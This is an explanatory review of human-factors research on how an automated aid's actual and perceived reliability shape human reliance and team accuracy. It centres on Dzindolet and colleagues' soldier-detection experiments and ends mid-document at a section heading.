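# Perceived and Actual Reliability of Automation, and Their Effects on Human-Machine Team Performance

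## Reliability, belief about reliability, and the joint result

Many jobs pair a person with an automated aid, such as an alarm, a detector, a diagnostic program or an AI adviser. The aid offers an answer, and the person makes the final decision. These aids make mistakes, and a user's estimate of how often an aid is right can differ greatly from its measured reliability. Since the 1980s, researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have asked how much this gap matters, and in particular whether the team gains more from a more reliable machine or from a user who judges the machine's reliability more accurately.

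In experiments reported in *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), people looked at a photograph of open terrain for about three quarters of a second and had to decide whether a camouflaged soldier was in it. A computer program scanned the same photograph for contrasts that suggested a human being, then displayed "present" or "absent". The program was sometimes wrong. People saw its answer and made the final decision. The experiments continued in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003).

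### Belief, attitude and behaviour

Suppose an engineer runs the detector on 200 photographs and it is correct on 180. Its actual reliability, the measured share of cases it gets right, is then 90%. That figure holds for the test conditions, but the same program might score much lower on photographs taken in fog or of soldiers with better camouflage.

A user who has never seen the test results works through forty photographs, remembers a handful of bad mistakes, and would guess if asked that the detector is right about 70% of the time. This estimate is the detector's perceived reliability. Calibration means the match between perceived and actual reliability, and here it is poor: the guess is twenty points too low. A user can also fail to tell detectors apart. Someone who puts a 60% detector at 68% and a 95% detector at 72% has what Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), call poor resolution,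 because a large difference between the machines shows up as a small one in the user's mind. (Lee and See apply both words, calibration and resolution, to trust rather than to a numerical estimate.)

Trust is different from the estimate. Lee and See define it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the person is vulnerable and the outcome is uncertain. They place trust in a chain taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. The user's 70% guess is a belief, their unease about the detector is an attitude, their resolve to double-check every "absent" is an intention, and what they do with the next photograph is behaviour. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice or leaving the task to it.

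Trust depends on more than perceived reliability. Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the automation does, including its record), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A user who learns that a detector responds only to contrast may distrust it on a hazy photograph, even if its overall record is good.

Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Operators may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affects the decision. A tired user with 500 photographs to review by noon may follow a detector they do not trust. A questionnaire about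 trust therefore cannot replace a record of what people did, though many studies have treated the two as interchangeable.

If the user already thought "present" and the detector also answered "present", the final decision doesn't show whether the user relied on the detector. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes this point about AI advice in general. Because only disagreements are informative, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own judgment.

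Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined two ways of getting reliance wrong. Misuse is relying on a system when one would do better not to, and disuse is not relying on it when one would do better to. Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as a case of misuse. Its crew did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is from some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and so reduced the benefits the controllers could have brought.

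Nobody can recognise misuse or disuse from behaviour alone. Ignoring a detector that is 90% accurate is disuse for someone who gets 75% of the photographs right unaided, but sensible for someone who gets 98% right. If the user in the example knows their own accuracy is 75% and guesses that the detector's is 70%, ignoring it is a reasonable choice. It is still disuse, because the detector is actually 90% accurate, and team performance (the accuracy that person and detector achieve together) will stay close to the user's unaided accuracy.

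### Misses and false alarms

A reliability figure such as 90% does not distinguish between misses, which are failures to report something present, and false alarms, which are reports of something absent. For example, suppose that 100 of 200 photographs contain a soldier. One detector misses 20 of the soldiers and raises no false alarms. Another finds all 100 but also reports a soldier in 20 of the photographs without one. Both are 90% reliable. The first detector is always right when it reports "present", but it is right in only 100 of 120 cases, or 83%, when it reports "absent". These percentages are reversed for the second detector.

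A sensible user would accept every "present" from the first detector and recheck each "absent", and would do the opposite with the second. Someone who believed either detector was about 90% reliable would be perfectly calibrated but still wouldn't know which answers to check. The two kinds of error may also differ in seriousness. Dzindolet and colleagues told their participants that both were equally serious, which keeps an experiment simple, but on a real battlefield missing a soldier may be far worse than taking an unnecessary second look.

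The difference grows when the target is rare. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 photographs contain a soldier, and the detector finds nine of them but raises a false alarm on one in ten of the rest. It is right on 900 photographs, so its reliability is again 90%. But it shows "present" 108 times, and 99 of those are false alarms. A user who attends mainly to the alarms will see a machine that is wrong more than nine times in ten.

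Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) applied this argument to cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. They argued that collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning system with a low false-alarm rate can be wrong most of the time when it sounds. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and trace them to designers who balance false alarms against misses without considering how rare the event is. The overall percentage of correct answers can also make a machine look better than it is. A machine that always answered "absent" would be right on 990 of the 1,000 photographs, but it would be useless because it would never detect a target.

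### The accuracy of the team

Leave the two kinds of error aside for now and treat accuracy as a single number. Let *h* be the accuracy of the user working alone, *r* the accuracy of the aid, and *p* the share of decisions that the user hands to the aid. If the user chooses those decisions without any sense of whether the aid is right on them, then

team accuracy = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *h*

With *h* = 0.75, *r* = 0.90 and *p* = 0.2, this comes to 0.18 + 0.60 = 0.78. In the table, the aid's reliability and the user's reliance on it vary, while the user's own accuracy stays at 0.75.

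| | Aid's accuracy (*r*) | Share handed over (*p*) | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good detector, little reliance | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.78 |
| Better detector, little reliance | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.79 |
| Perfect detector, little reliance | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Good detector, heavy reliance | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.87 |
| Poor detector, little reliance | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| Poor detector, heavy reliance | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.63 |

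Raising the detector's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95 halves its errors but improves the team's accuracy by only one percentage point, from 0.78 to 0.79. Even a perfect detector would bring the team only to 0.80, because the user still decides four out of five photographs alone. If the detector stays at 0.90 and the user hands over four fifths of the decisions, the team reaches 0.87.

The formula does not include perceived reliability, so the user's opinion of the detector can affect the result only through *p*. If a training course corrected the user's estimate from 70% to 90% but did not change their behaviour, the team's accuracy would stay the same.

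The poor detector is right 0.60 of the time, less often than the user, at 0.75. Someone who thinks highly of it and hands over four fifths of the decisions scores 0.63, twelve points lower than they would have scored alone. A sceptic who hands over one fifth loses only three points. Whether greater belief in a detector helps or harms the joint result depends on the sign of *r* − *h*, and therefore on the detector's actual reliability.

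Whether belief or the machine's reliability matters more depends on the user and the aid. The table shows a large gain from reliance because it describes a user who relies very little on an aid much better than they are. A small improvement in *r* raises the joint result by *p* times its size, and a small increase in *p* raises it by *r* − *h* times its size. Raising the detector from 0.90 to 0.95 therefore adds four points for a user who already hands over four fifths of the decisions, compared with one point for a user who hands over one fifth. For an expert who scores 0.88 alone, moving from *p* = 0.2 to *p* = 0.8 with the 0.90 detector adds barely more than one point.

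The formula also implies that an aid hurts performance when it is less reliable than the user working alone, so the threshold varies between users. A 70% reliable aid would help someone who scores 60% alone but hurt someone who scores 75%. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, notes that earlier meta-analyses put the threshold at about 70%, but warns that this is an average over a great variety of studies.

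Because the formula is linear in *p*, a user who cannot judge individual answers does best by always following whichever is more accurate, the aid or themselves. To do this, they only have to judge correctly which of the two that is. A user with 75% accuracy who estimates the 90% detector's accuracy at 80% is off by ten points, but loses nothing if they always follow it. If they estimate it at 74% and therefore never follow it, they lose the full fifteen points it could have added. The size of a calibration error is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost, and misjudging one's own accuracy can do as much harm as misjudging the machine's. Real users seldom follow an aid either always or never. Lee and See describe reliance as often a graded process, which is why intermediate values of *p* are worth studying.

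### Telling good advice from bad

The result above depends mainly on the assumption that the user cannot tell when the aid is right. In a variant of the example, the user judges every photograph before seeing the detector's answer and chooses between the two answers only when they disagree. If the mistakes of user and detector are independent, both are right on 67.5% of photographs, the detector alone is right on 22.5%, the user alone on 7.5%, and both are wrong on 2.5%. A user who sides with the detector in a random 80% of disagreements scores 0.87, as the formula predicts. A user who always sided with whichever was right would score 0.975, better than either could do alone. Even if the user sides with the detector in exactly 80% of disagreements, the score can range from 0.84 to 0.96, depending on which disagreements those are.

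Schoeffer and colleagues show how wide the range can become. If an AI is right on 70% of two-way decisions and a person follows 70% of its recommendations, the final accuracy can fall anywhere between 40% and 100%. A person who cannot tell good recommendations from bad would average 58%. That is lower than the formula above would give for a user with any skill of their own, because overriding a recommendation here means giving the opposite answer, which is right only 30% of the time.

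*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice, under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. Over-reliance and under-reliance resemble misuse and disuse, but they are judged in hindsight, by whether the advice in each decision turned out to be correct. Misuse and disuse depend on whether the user would have done better to rely on the automation. Dzindolet and colleagues had already measured something close to over-reliance and under-reliance when they recorded users' error rates separately for photographs where the detector was wrong and photographs where it was right.

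Such measures can show misuse rising even as the team becomes more accurate. In the earlier example, the 75% user and the 90% detector make independent mistakes, and the user cannot tell good answers from bad. As *p* rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the error rate climbs from 40% to 85% where the detector is wrong and falls from 20% to 5% where it is right. Misuse more than doubles on the first measure, but the team's accuracy rises from 0.78 to 0.87 because the detector is right far more often than it is wrong. Guo and colleagues object to the case-by-case definition for this reason. They distinguish between the loss from following an AI too often or too seldom and the loss from following it on the wrong occasions.

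Experiments have given mixed results on whether people can tell good advice from bad. Guo and colleagues point to many studies in which the human-AI team did worse than the AI alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, a study from July 2026, found the opposite. A default judgment is a court ruling against a party that never answered the claim, and participants checked whether cases met the requirements for one, with or without an AI assistant. The assisted reviewers generally did better than both the unassisted reviewers and the assistant alone. They followed some wrong recommendations on points that unassisted reviewers got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes and gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones. Choosing blindly between their own answers and the assistant's could not have produced better results than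 the more accurate of the two. So unless the assistant also made them read the files more carefully, the reviewers must have been telling good advice from bad at least some of the time.

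## 1985 to 2002: from more reliable aids to the study of how users judge them

Designers commonly try to improve a human-machine team by making the automated aid more reliable, according to Dzindolet and colleagues. Several experiments since the 1970s had found that people and aids could do better together than apart. Between 1985 and 2002, however, a series of results showed that a more accurate machine does not always make the team more accurate, and psychologists began to ask what users believed about their machines and about themselves.

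### The machine's best setting and the team's

An alarm reduces its evidence to a number and sounds when that number passes a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff catches more real faults but also produces more false alarms. Moving the cutoff changes the balance between missed faults and false alarms, but it doesn't make the alarm better at telling faults from harmless cases.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, studied how a machine's alert cutoff affects the combined performance of the machine and its operator. They considered flight decks, automated factories and power-plant control rooms, where a machine alerts an operator, who then examines the data and confirms or rejects the alert. Designers usually pick the cutoff that gives the machine its own best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods treated the operator and machine as two detectors watching noisy,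 partly correlated channels, and showed that this cutoff does not give the best result for the two together.

For example, suppose faults and harmless cases are equally common, and the machine sounds an alarm for 84% of the faults and 16% of the harmless cases, so it is right 84% of the time. The operator checks only the cases with an alarm, and confirms 84% of the real faults and 16% of the false alarms. Together they catch 71% of the faults and wrongly report 3% of the harmless cases, so their joint accuracy is also 84%. If the machine's cutoff is lowered so that it sounds an alarm for 93% of the faults and 31% of the harmless cases, its own accuracy drops to 81%. The pair's accuracy rises to 87%, because the operator can reject false alarms but can't catch faults that set off no alarm.

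The lower cutoff also gives the operator more alarms to check. If the extra work leads them to dismiss one alarm in five without looking, joint accuracy falls to 79%. Sorkin and Woods found this kind of sensitivity in their own model: the result depended heavily on how the operator's way of monitoring combined with the machine's cutoff. They concluded that designers could gain a lot by choosing the cutoff with the operator's workload in mind. (The example assumes that the two make independent errors. If operator and machine tend to stumble over the same cases, the second look is worth less.)

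Their result concerns the placement of the cutoff. It does not settle whether a machine that is better at telling faults from harmless cases would improve the team, though in most circumstances one would expect it to. But it established that choosing the best machine for a team requires knowing how the human will respond to it.

Operators who look at every case must instead combine the machine's answer with their own impression. If the soldier detector has the same hit rate of 84% and false-alarm rate of 16%, the odds that a soldier is there rise by a factor of about five (84 divided by 16) when it shows "present". A user whose own glimpse suggested odds of three to one against a soldier should therefore change their mind. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) credits Robinson and Sorkin (1985) with suggesting that people shift their own cutoff in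 the direction of the aid's answer, but by less than they should. Someone who does this acts as though the aid were less reliable than it is, whatever reliability they would state if asked.

### Trust set against self-confidence

In papers of 1987 and 1994, Muir drew on research on trust between people to explain how operators respond to machines. As Dzindolet and colleagues summarise it, Muir expected people to trust automation that is predictable and dependable and that inspires faith in how it will behave in unfamiliar situations. Muir also predicted that trust would drop quickly after a failure and recover slowly as the machine worked without error.

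Muir thought that trust would grow first from predictability, then from dependability and finally from faith, but *Revisiting Trust in Machines* notes that results Muir published with Moray in 1996 suggested the reverse order. But when Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the 1996 study with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. Muir's more durable contribution was to treat the operator's attitude as something to measure, alongside the machine's error rate.

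Lee and Moray did this with a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant, which participants ran for two hours a day over three days. Participants could run each of the plant's three subsystems by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and could easily switch at any time. One subsystem failed from time to time under either kind of control. At the end of each session, participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in running the plant manually.

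Operators' use of the controllers varied with the relation between their ratings of trust and self-confidence. The dissertation behind this work, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), fitted a time-series model that combined trust, self-confidence and a fixed bias for each operator. The model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in use of the three controllers, and it also described their use in a further experiment with different faults. The fixed biases matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation.

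These percentages should be interpreted with care because they include the biases. Dzindolet and colleagues report that participants differed greatly, and that once they had assigned a subsystem to manual or automatic control, they seldom changed it during the session, even after a failure. A model can fit such behavior well largely by including each person's preference for or against automation. Lee did find that trust changed, with the effect of a fault spread over several trials. But trust could evidently fall somewhat before anyone changed the control setting, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that operators respond promptly to each failure.

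Lee also found that operators checked a controller more often when they did not trust it. An operator who checks often is more likely to catch the next fault, so trust can affect the result even when nobody changes who is in control.

### Unnoticed failures at 87.5% and at 56.25%

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports a case in which users did not watch a poor machine more closely than a good one, so they had not adjusted to what the machine actually did. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They did the tracking and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions. The participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

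Reliability here meant the share of malfunctions that the routine detected, regardless of false alarms. It stayed at 87.5% for some participants and 56.25% for others, and switched between the two every ten minutes for the rest. After about twenty minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine had changing reliability. The level of reliability made no such difference, and people over-relied on the constant routine whether that level was high or low.

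At 56.25% reliability, the routine misses seven of every sixteen malfunctions, compared with two of every sixteen at 87.5%. Users of the less reliable routine had more than three times as many chances to discover that it needed watching, but they still didn't watch it enough. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who found the same pattern in 1997, proposed that all users begin with similar trust, and that fluctuating reliability reduces this trust and makes users more alert.

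Under that proposal, the cause is what users believe, but another result from the 1993 study points to attention. When monitoring was the participants' only task, they caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. Removing the tracking and fuel tasks gave them more time to watch the routine but no reason to think it less reliable. *Humans and Automation*, by Parasuraman and Riley, accordingly lists workload among the influences on monitoring, along with the automation's reliability and consistency. The experiment is good evidence that a machine's average reliability need not determine how closely people watch it, but much weaker evidence that perceived reliability does.

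### The framework of automation use

By 2001 the findings looked inconsistent. Riley (1994) and Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000) had found that people relied more on automation that was more reliable, but no such effect had appeared in the flight-simulation studies or in one of the soldier-detection experiments. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet and colleagues tried to explain both sets of results.

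In their account, a user's view of the aid begins with its actual reliability, but a "bias toward automation" distorts it. This is the expectation, before any experience with the aid, that machines perform very well. Together the record and the bias produce the aid's perceived reliability. The user's view of themselves has a similar origin. It starts from their actual skill, which self-serving biases then inflate, much as people exaggerate their contribution to a group's work or underestimate how long their own projects will take. The user compares the two estimates, and Dzindolet and colleagues call the result the aid's perceived utility. Written as a difference, with *r* for the aid's accuracy and *h* for the user's own,

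perceived utility = perceived *r* − perceived *h*

A positive difference favours using the aid, and a negative one favours doing the job oneself. Misuse is likely when the user perceives a positive difference but the actual difference, *r* − *h*, is negative, and disuse is likely in the opposite case.

According to Dzindolet and colleagues, greater reliability increases use of an aid only when it raises the aid's perceived reliability above the user's perceived own reliability. Suppose a detector is 90% accurate and its user 75%, but the user estimates 80% for the detector and 85% for themselves. The user prefers to work alone, even though the detector is fifteen points more accurate. If engineers improve the detector to 94% and the user's estimate of it rises to 83%, the user still prefers to work alone. Another small improvement might raise the estimate above 85% and abruptly change the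 user's behaviour. On this view, an experiment that compares two aids should find a large effect of reliability if they fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and no effect if they fall on the same side.

In 1998, Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman proposed a simpler rival model, Argument-based Probabilistic Trust, which equates trust with the user's prediction of how reliable the system will be in a given situation. In Muir's account, predicted reliability accompanies trust but is not identical to it. Dzindolet and colleagues were not much concerned with which account was right. They objected that people cannot decide whether to use an aid from an estimate of its reliability alone, because the choice also depends on how well they expect to do without it. The pasteurization experiments support this objection, because self-confidence helped to explain which controllers people used.

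The probabilistic model has the advantage of tying the prediction to a situation, so a user can expect a detector to do well in bright light and badly in fog. A single comparison of overall accuracy cannot represent these expectations, though they may sensibly lead the user to follow the aid on some photographs and ignore it on others. One could fix the framework by making the comparison separately for each kind of case.

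A harder problem is that the threshold can explain almost any result after the fact. If reliability affects use, the aids must have been on opposite sides of the threshold, and if it has no effect, they must have been on the same side. Dzindolet and colleagues explain the flight-simulation studies this way, but they cite no estimates by participants of the routine's performance and their own, which would be needed to test the explanation. It also seems unlikely that participants thought a routine that missed nearly half of all malfunctions was better than they were.

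Perceived utility is only part of the framework. A user who thinks highly of the aid may also feel dispensable and put in less effort, as people do in groups with a more able colleague. Effort also depends on other tasks, fatigue, boredom, the bother of switching between manual and automatic control, the rewards for success and the penalties for failure. This gives Dzindolet and colleagues a second, more convincing explanation of the 1993 result: monitoring took more effort when participants had three tasks to perform, so they left it to the machine.

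### Advice before the decision and advice after it

The experimental evidence for the framework comes mainly from two versions of the soldier-detection task. In one, 91 students viewed 226 slides and saw the detector's answer before giving their own. The detector was right on 60%, 75% or 90% of the slides, depending on the group. Students erred on 27% of the slides where the detector was wrong and 13% of those where it was right, and the pattern was the same at all three levels of reliability. Dzindolet and colleagues took the higher figure as a measure of misuse and the lower one as a measure of disuse, and concluded that misuse was more common.

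The figures do not quite support that conclusion. A 90% detector is wrong on only 20 of 200 slides, so an error rate of .27 on those slides gives about five mistakes. An error rate of .13 on the other 180 gives about 23. So with the best detector, students made most of their mistakes by rejecting or failing to use a correct answer. With the 60% detector, the same rates give about 22 mistakes where it was wrong and 16 where it was right.

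In the simple model from the introduction, a user hands a share *p* of decisions to the aid without knowing when it is right. Under this model, *p* equals the gap between the two error rates, which is only .14, and the students' own accuracy is about 85%. These estimates are rough because Dzindolet and colleagues derived the error rates from a signal-detection analysis, not a plain count. If the students handed over about a seventh of their decisions at every level of reliability, they relied too much on the 60% detector and too little on the 90% one. The lack of any adjustment to the detector's actual reliability is a more informative finding than the gap between .27 and .13.

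In the other version, students gave an answer for each slide and rated their confidence before seeing what the detector had displayed. After about 200 slides, some students learned how many errors they and the detector had made. The students then chose whether their own answers or the detector's would count on ten randomly selected slides. Each correct answer earned them fifty cents in cafeteria coupons. Even among those who had just learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own answers. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues in 1999, 67% did so although the aid had made half as many errors as they had.

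Dzindolet and colleagues explain the contrast by automation bias, Mosier and Skitka's 1996 term for using a machine's answer as a shortcut instead of looking for and weighing the evidence. Automation bias is a way of deciding, whereas the similarly named bias toward automation is an expectation about quality. When "present" is already on the screen, it is easiest to accept it. In a 1994 study by Layton, Smith and McCoy, pilots explored fewer alternatives after a computer had offered them a flight plan, even though the plan was poor. In 1995, the crew of an American Airlines flight to Cali picked the first navigation beacon on their computer's list, which was the one for Bogotá, and the aircraft turned off course and hit a mountain.

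Advice that arrives after the decision can no longer save the user any work. It either matches or contradicts the answer the user already has, and without feedback on who was right, a confident user may read every contradiction as the detector's mistake. The 75% accurate user and 90% accurate detector from the introduction make independent errors, so they disagree on 30% of the slides. A user who blames the detector each time will conclude that it is only 70% accurate and that they themselves hardly ever err. Both misjudgments lower the aid's perceived utility, so the same machine that people followed too readily in the other procedure looks inferior in this one.

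Feedback should correct this, and Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce reported in 2000 that telling users about the detector's better performance, after each slide or at the end, reduced disuse. But the 81% had received such information, so misjudged accuracy cannot fully explain the disuse. Only 23% of the students in one experiment said they made their choice because they trusted the detector less than themselves. Others felt they should earn their coupons through their own work. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that some also wanted to feel in control, since many of those who had made about as many errors as the aid noted that they would gain nothing by switching, and still chose to rely on themselves.

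The stakes were also tiny. For a student who was right on 75% of slides, with a detector that made half as many errors, the better choice was worth about 60 cents on average. A wish to be judged on one's own answers could easily outweigh that. Dzindolet and colleagues are inconsistent about the effect of larger stakes. Their account of motivation implies that people who care more about the outcome will work harder and use automation less, and they mention Gulf War soldiers who turned off their automated systems. But they also predict that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse in their experiments.

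Another weakness of the comparison is that the two procedures differed in more than the order of advice. Students who saw the advice first could use it on every slide, and the researchers inferred reliance from their errors. Students who saw it afterwards made a single choice, for money, when the work was over. Dzindolet and colleagues call the comparison indirect evidence, which seems right. The order of advice probably matters, but these experiments cannot separate its effect from the effect of making one all-or-nothing choice instead of many small decisions.

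### Where the perfect automation schema came from

Before the slides began, the researchers asked some students to predict how many errors their aid would make in 200 trials. Half expected help from the contrast detector and half expected the previous participant's answers. The researchers warned both groups that the aid was not perfect. On average, the students predicted 14.19 errors from the machine and 46.17 from the person, or accuracies of about 93% and 77%.

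In three experiments with a total of nearly 275 students, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) found that participants tended to rely on themselves rather than on any aid. Participants said they favoured automated aids over human ones, but they were more likely to disuse the automated aid.

To explain this reversal, the researchers assumed that people have a "perfect automation" schema, an expectation that machines perform almost without error. Suppose an aid makes 20 errors in 200 trials. This would disappoint students who think the aid is a machine, because they predicted only 14 errors, and each mistake would be a small surprise. The same record would impress students who think the aid is another student, because they predicted more than 40. If people remember surprising events, the machine's mistakes would also weigh more in the estimate they form afterwards.

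In 2002 this explanation was inferred from a puzzling pattern, and its assumption that errors by a machine stand out more had not yet been tested directly. A competing explanation, that people feel they ought to rely on their own work, cannot account for the reversal. In one of the experiments, 44% of the students with a human aid gave that reason, compared with 17% of those with a machine, so by itself the feeling should have produced more disuse of human aids. Later tests have been less favorable to the schema. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, for instance, found that participants were no less forgiving of failures by a machine than of failures by other support agents.

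The schema also complicates the framework, in which the bias toward automation raises the aid's perceived reliability. If high expectations make errors more noticeable, the same bias can lower perceived reliability once the aid has made a few mistakes. Whether users overestimate or underestimate the aid's reliability would then depend on when they are asked. Dzindolet's group took up this question in 2003.

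Work by Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang in 2001 belongs to the study of how users judge aids. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites Wiegmann and colleagues as finding that people who have used an imperfect aid often underestimate its reliability. Swanson (2010), in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, cites the 2001 study as evidence that users rely too little on aids that sometimes fail. Underestimating an aid's reliability reduces accuracy when it leads users to reject an aid that is more accurate than they are.

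Swanson describes a related result that Wiegmann published in 2002. Some participants agreed with an 80% reliable aid most of the time and were about 80% accurate, while others agreed with the same aid less often and were less accurate. Participants were not assigned to agree or disagree, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result is what one would expect if the second group had little ability to tell the aid's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

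Wickens and Xu (2002), in *Automation Trust, Reliability and Attention*, reviewed experiments on imperfect automation. They found that the automation's reliability was relatively weakly related to how much it helped when it worked or hurt when it failed. They also separated the harm from an aid's first failure from the harm from later ones, a difference that average reliability does not show.

Later research has continued to show that making an aid more reliable does not ensure that people use it well. In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) gave 127 people a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid, varying the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. Performance with the aid was always below what the best strategy would have achieved, and it fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. Part of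 this pattern would occur even if people treated every aid alike, because someone who lets the aid make few decisions loses more when the aid could help more.

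## 2003: three experiments on trust after an aid makes mistakes

Dzindolet's group had found that students expected a machine to make very few errors, yet often refused to let its answers count in place of their own. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson, Pomranky, Pierce and Beck, 2003) examined what happened to students' trust between that expectation and that refusal. The researchers measured trust before students used the soldier detector and again at the end, and they varied what students could find out about its mistakes. The results only partly support the conclusion readers have often drawn from them, that perceived reliability matters more to a team's performance than actual reliability.

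### The detectors and the ratings

The three experiments involved 219 students in all, according to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on how computer systems explain their output. The students received instructions that outlined how the contrast detector worked and warned that it was not always accurate. They then did the group's usual soldier-detection task with 200 slides of Fort Sill, an army post in Oklahoma. Before the first slide, they rated their trust in the detector, their confidence in it and in themselves, and how much they would rely on it. After the last slide, they gave these ratings again and explained them.

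The researchers also measured reliance by having students choose whether their own answers or the detector's would earn them a reward, as in the group's earlier experiments.

In Experiment 2, the superior detector made half as many errors as the students in Experiment 1 had made, and the inferior detector made twice as many. For example, if the students erred on 40 of 200 slides (80% accuracy), the superior detector would err on 20 (90%) and the inferior detector on 80 (60%). Such an inferior detector would be very poor, since guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

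At first, students considered the detector trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable detector, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. However, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* reports that they rated a reliable detector as more trustworthy than a less reliable one.

The paper's abstract gives the direction of these effects but no average ratings, percentages for the reward choice or test statistics. Without the averages, "distrusted" could mean anything from a modest fall in a high rating to outright rejection. The review also does not break down the 219 students by experiment.

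Some loss of trust was reasonable. Students in the group's earlier work had expected a machine to make about 14 errors in 200. If a detector makes 20, its users should trust it less than they did at the start.

### Totals without the individual answers

In 2001, Dzindolet and colleagues had suggested that a detector's reliability might influence people more if they received feedback throughout the task instead of a single figure near the start. Experiment 2 provided this feedback in a bar graph showing the running error rates of the student and the detector. Some students also saw the detector's answer to each slide after giving their own, while others never saw its answers.

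Students relied appropriately on a superior detector only if a graph continuously showed them that it was making fewer errors than they were, and they could not see its individual errors. The paper's most surprising result is that students who had the graph and also saw the answers made worse use of the detector, despite having more information. Because they had the graph, ignorance of the totals cannot explain why they turned the detector down.

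The comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing errors, because the researchers hid the detector's correct answers along with its wrong ones. Students who saw no answers also couldn't notice when they disagreed with the detector, and had no reason to feel that a machine was checking their work. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed more groups, such as one that saw the detector's answers only on slides it got right.

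Hiding the answers may not have completely hidden the errors, either. If the graph changed after every slide, an attentive student could have seen the detector's bar rise and known it had just made a mistake. Perhaps people forgive an error more easily when they see a slightly taller bar than when they see the word "absent" and a green circle just after seeing a soldier.

Hiding the answers is a suitable remedy for only some jobs. It could help an analyst decide whether to hand over a whole batch of photographs to a detector. But the detector cannot help with a particular photograph if nobody sees its answer, and users cannot follow the good answers and reject the bad ones.

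A milder remedy is to leave the answers visible and publish the machine's record. People tend to ignore alarms that have often sounded for no reason (the "cry wolf" effect). Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller in which publicising an alarm's trustworthiness reduced this effect. But in Experiment 2, a favourable record was not enough once students could also see the machine's mistakes.

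### The soldier the detector missed

The researchers proposed that students can lose trust in the detector when it makes a mistake on an easy slide. If a student spots the soldier at once and the detector then displays "absent", the student knows without feedback that the detector is wrong. The student may conclude that a machine that misses such an obvious target won't be much use on harder ones. The error then counts heavily against the detector, even if it has been right on many slides that the student got wrong.

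Such errors are likely whenever different slides are hard for people and for machines. Suppose 100 of the 200 slides are easy for the student and 100 are hard. The student makes 40 errors, all on the hard slides. The superior detector makes 20 errors, ten on the easy slides and ten on the hard ones.

On the easy slides, the student knows that the detector was wrong ten times and that they themselves were never wrong. On the hard slides, if the two make independent errors, they disagree 42 times, and the detector is right in 36 of those cases. Without feedback, the student cannot know this.

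A student who judged only by the easy slides would correctly estimate the detector's accuracy at 90% but put their own at 100%, when it is really 80%. That overestimate alone is enough to make them rely on themselves instead of the more accurate detector. If they also gave extra weight to the detector's obvious errors, they would underestimate its accuracy too.

Disuse can therefore arise because some errors are easier to see than others, without any special expectation about machines or any failure of memory. But this does not explain the behaviour of students who had the bar graph, since the graph gave them both totals. If obvious misses put these students off, it may have been because they treated a missed soldier as evidence of how the detector worked, and so of how it would do on other slides. A program that misses a soldier in plain view may indeed have a fault that would matter more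 in different terrain, but for slides like those the students had already seen, the totals were the better guide.

The perfect automation schema could have made each obvious miss more surprising. It is less clear that the superior detector's total number of errors was disappointing. The detector made half as many errors as the students, so its total would have exceeded the predicted 14 only if the students made more than 28.

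The experiments did not compare misses on easy slides with misses on hard ones, so in 2003 the mechanism was a plausible conjecture about why visible errors damaged trust so much. Other researchers tested it later.

### Explaining the mistakes

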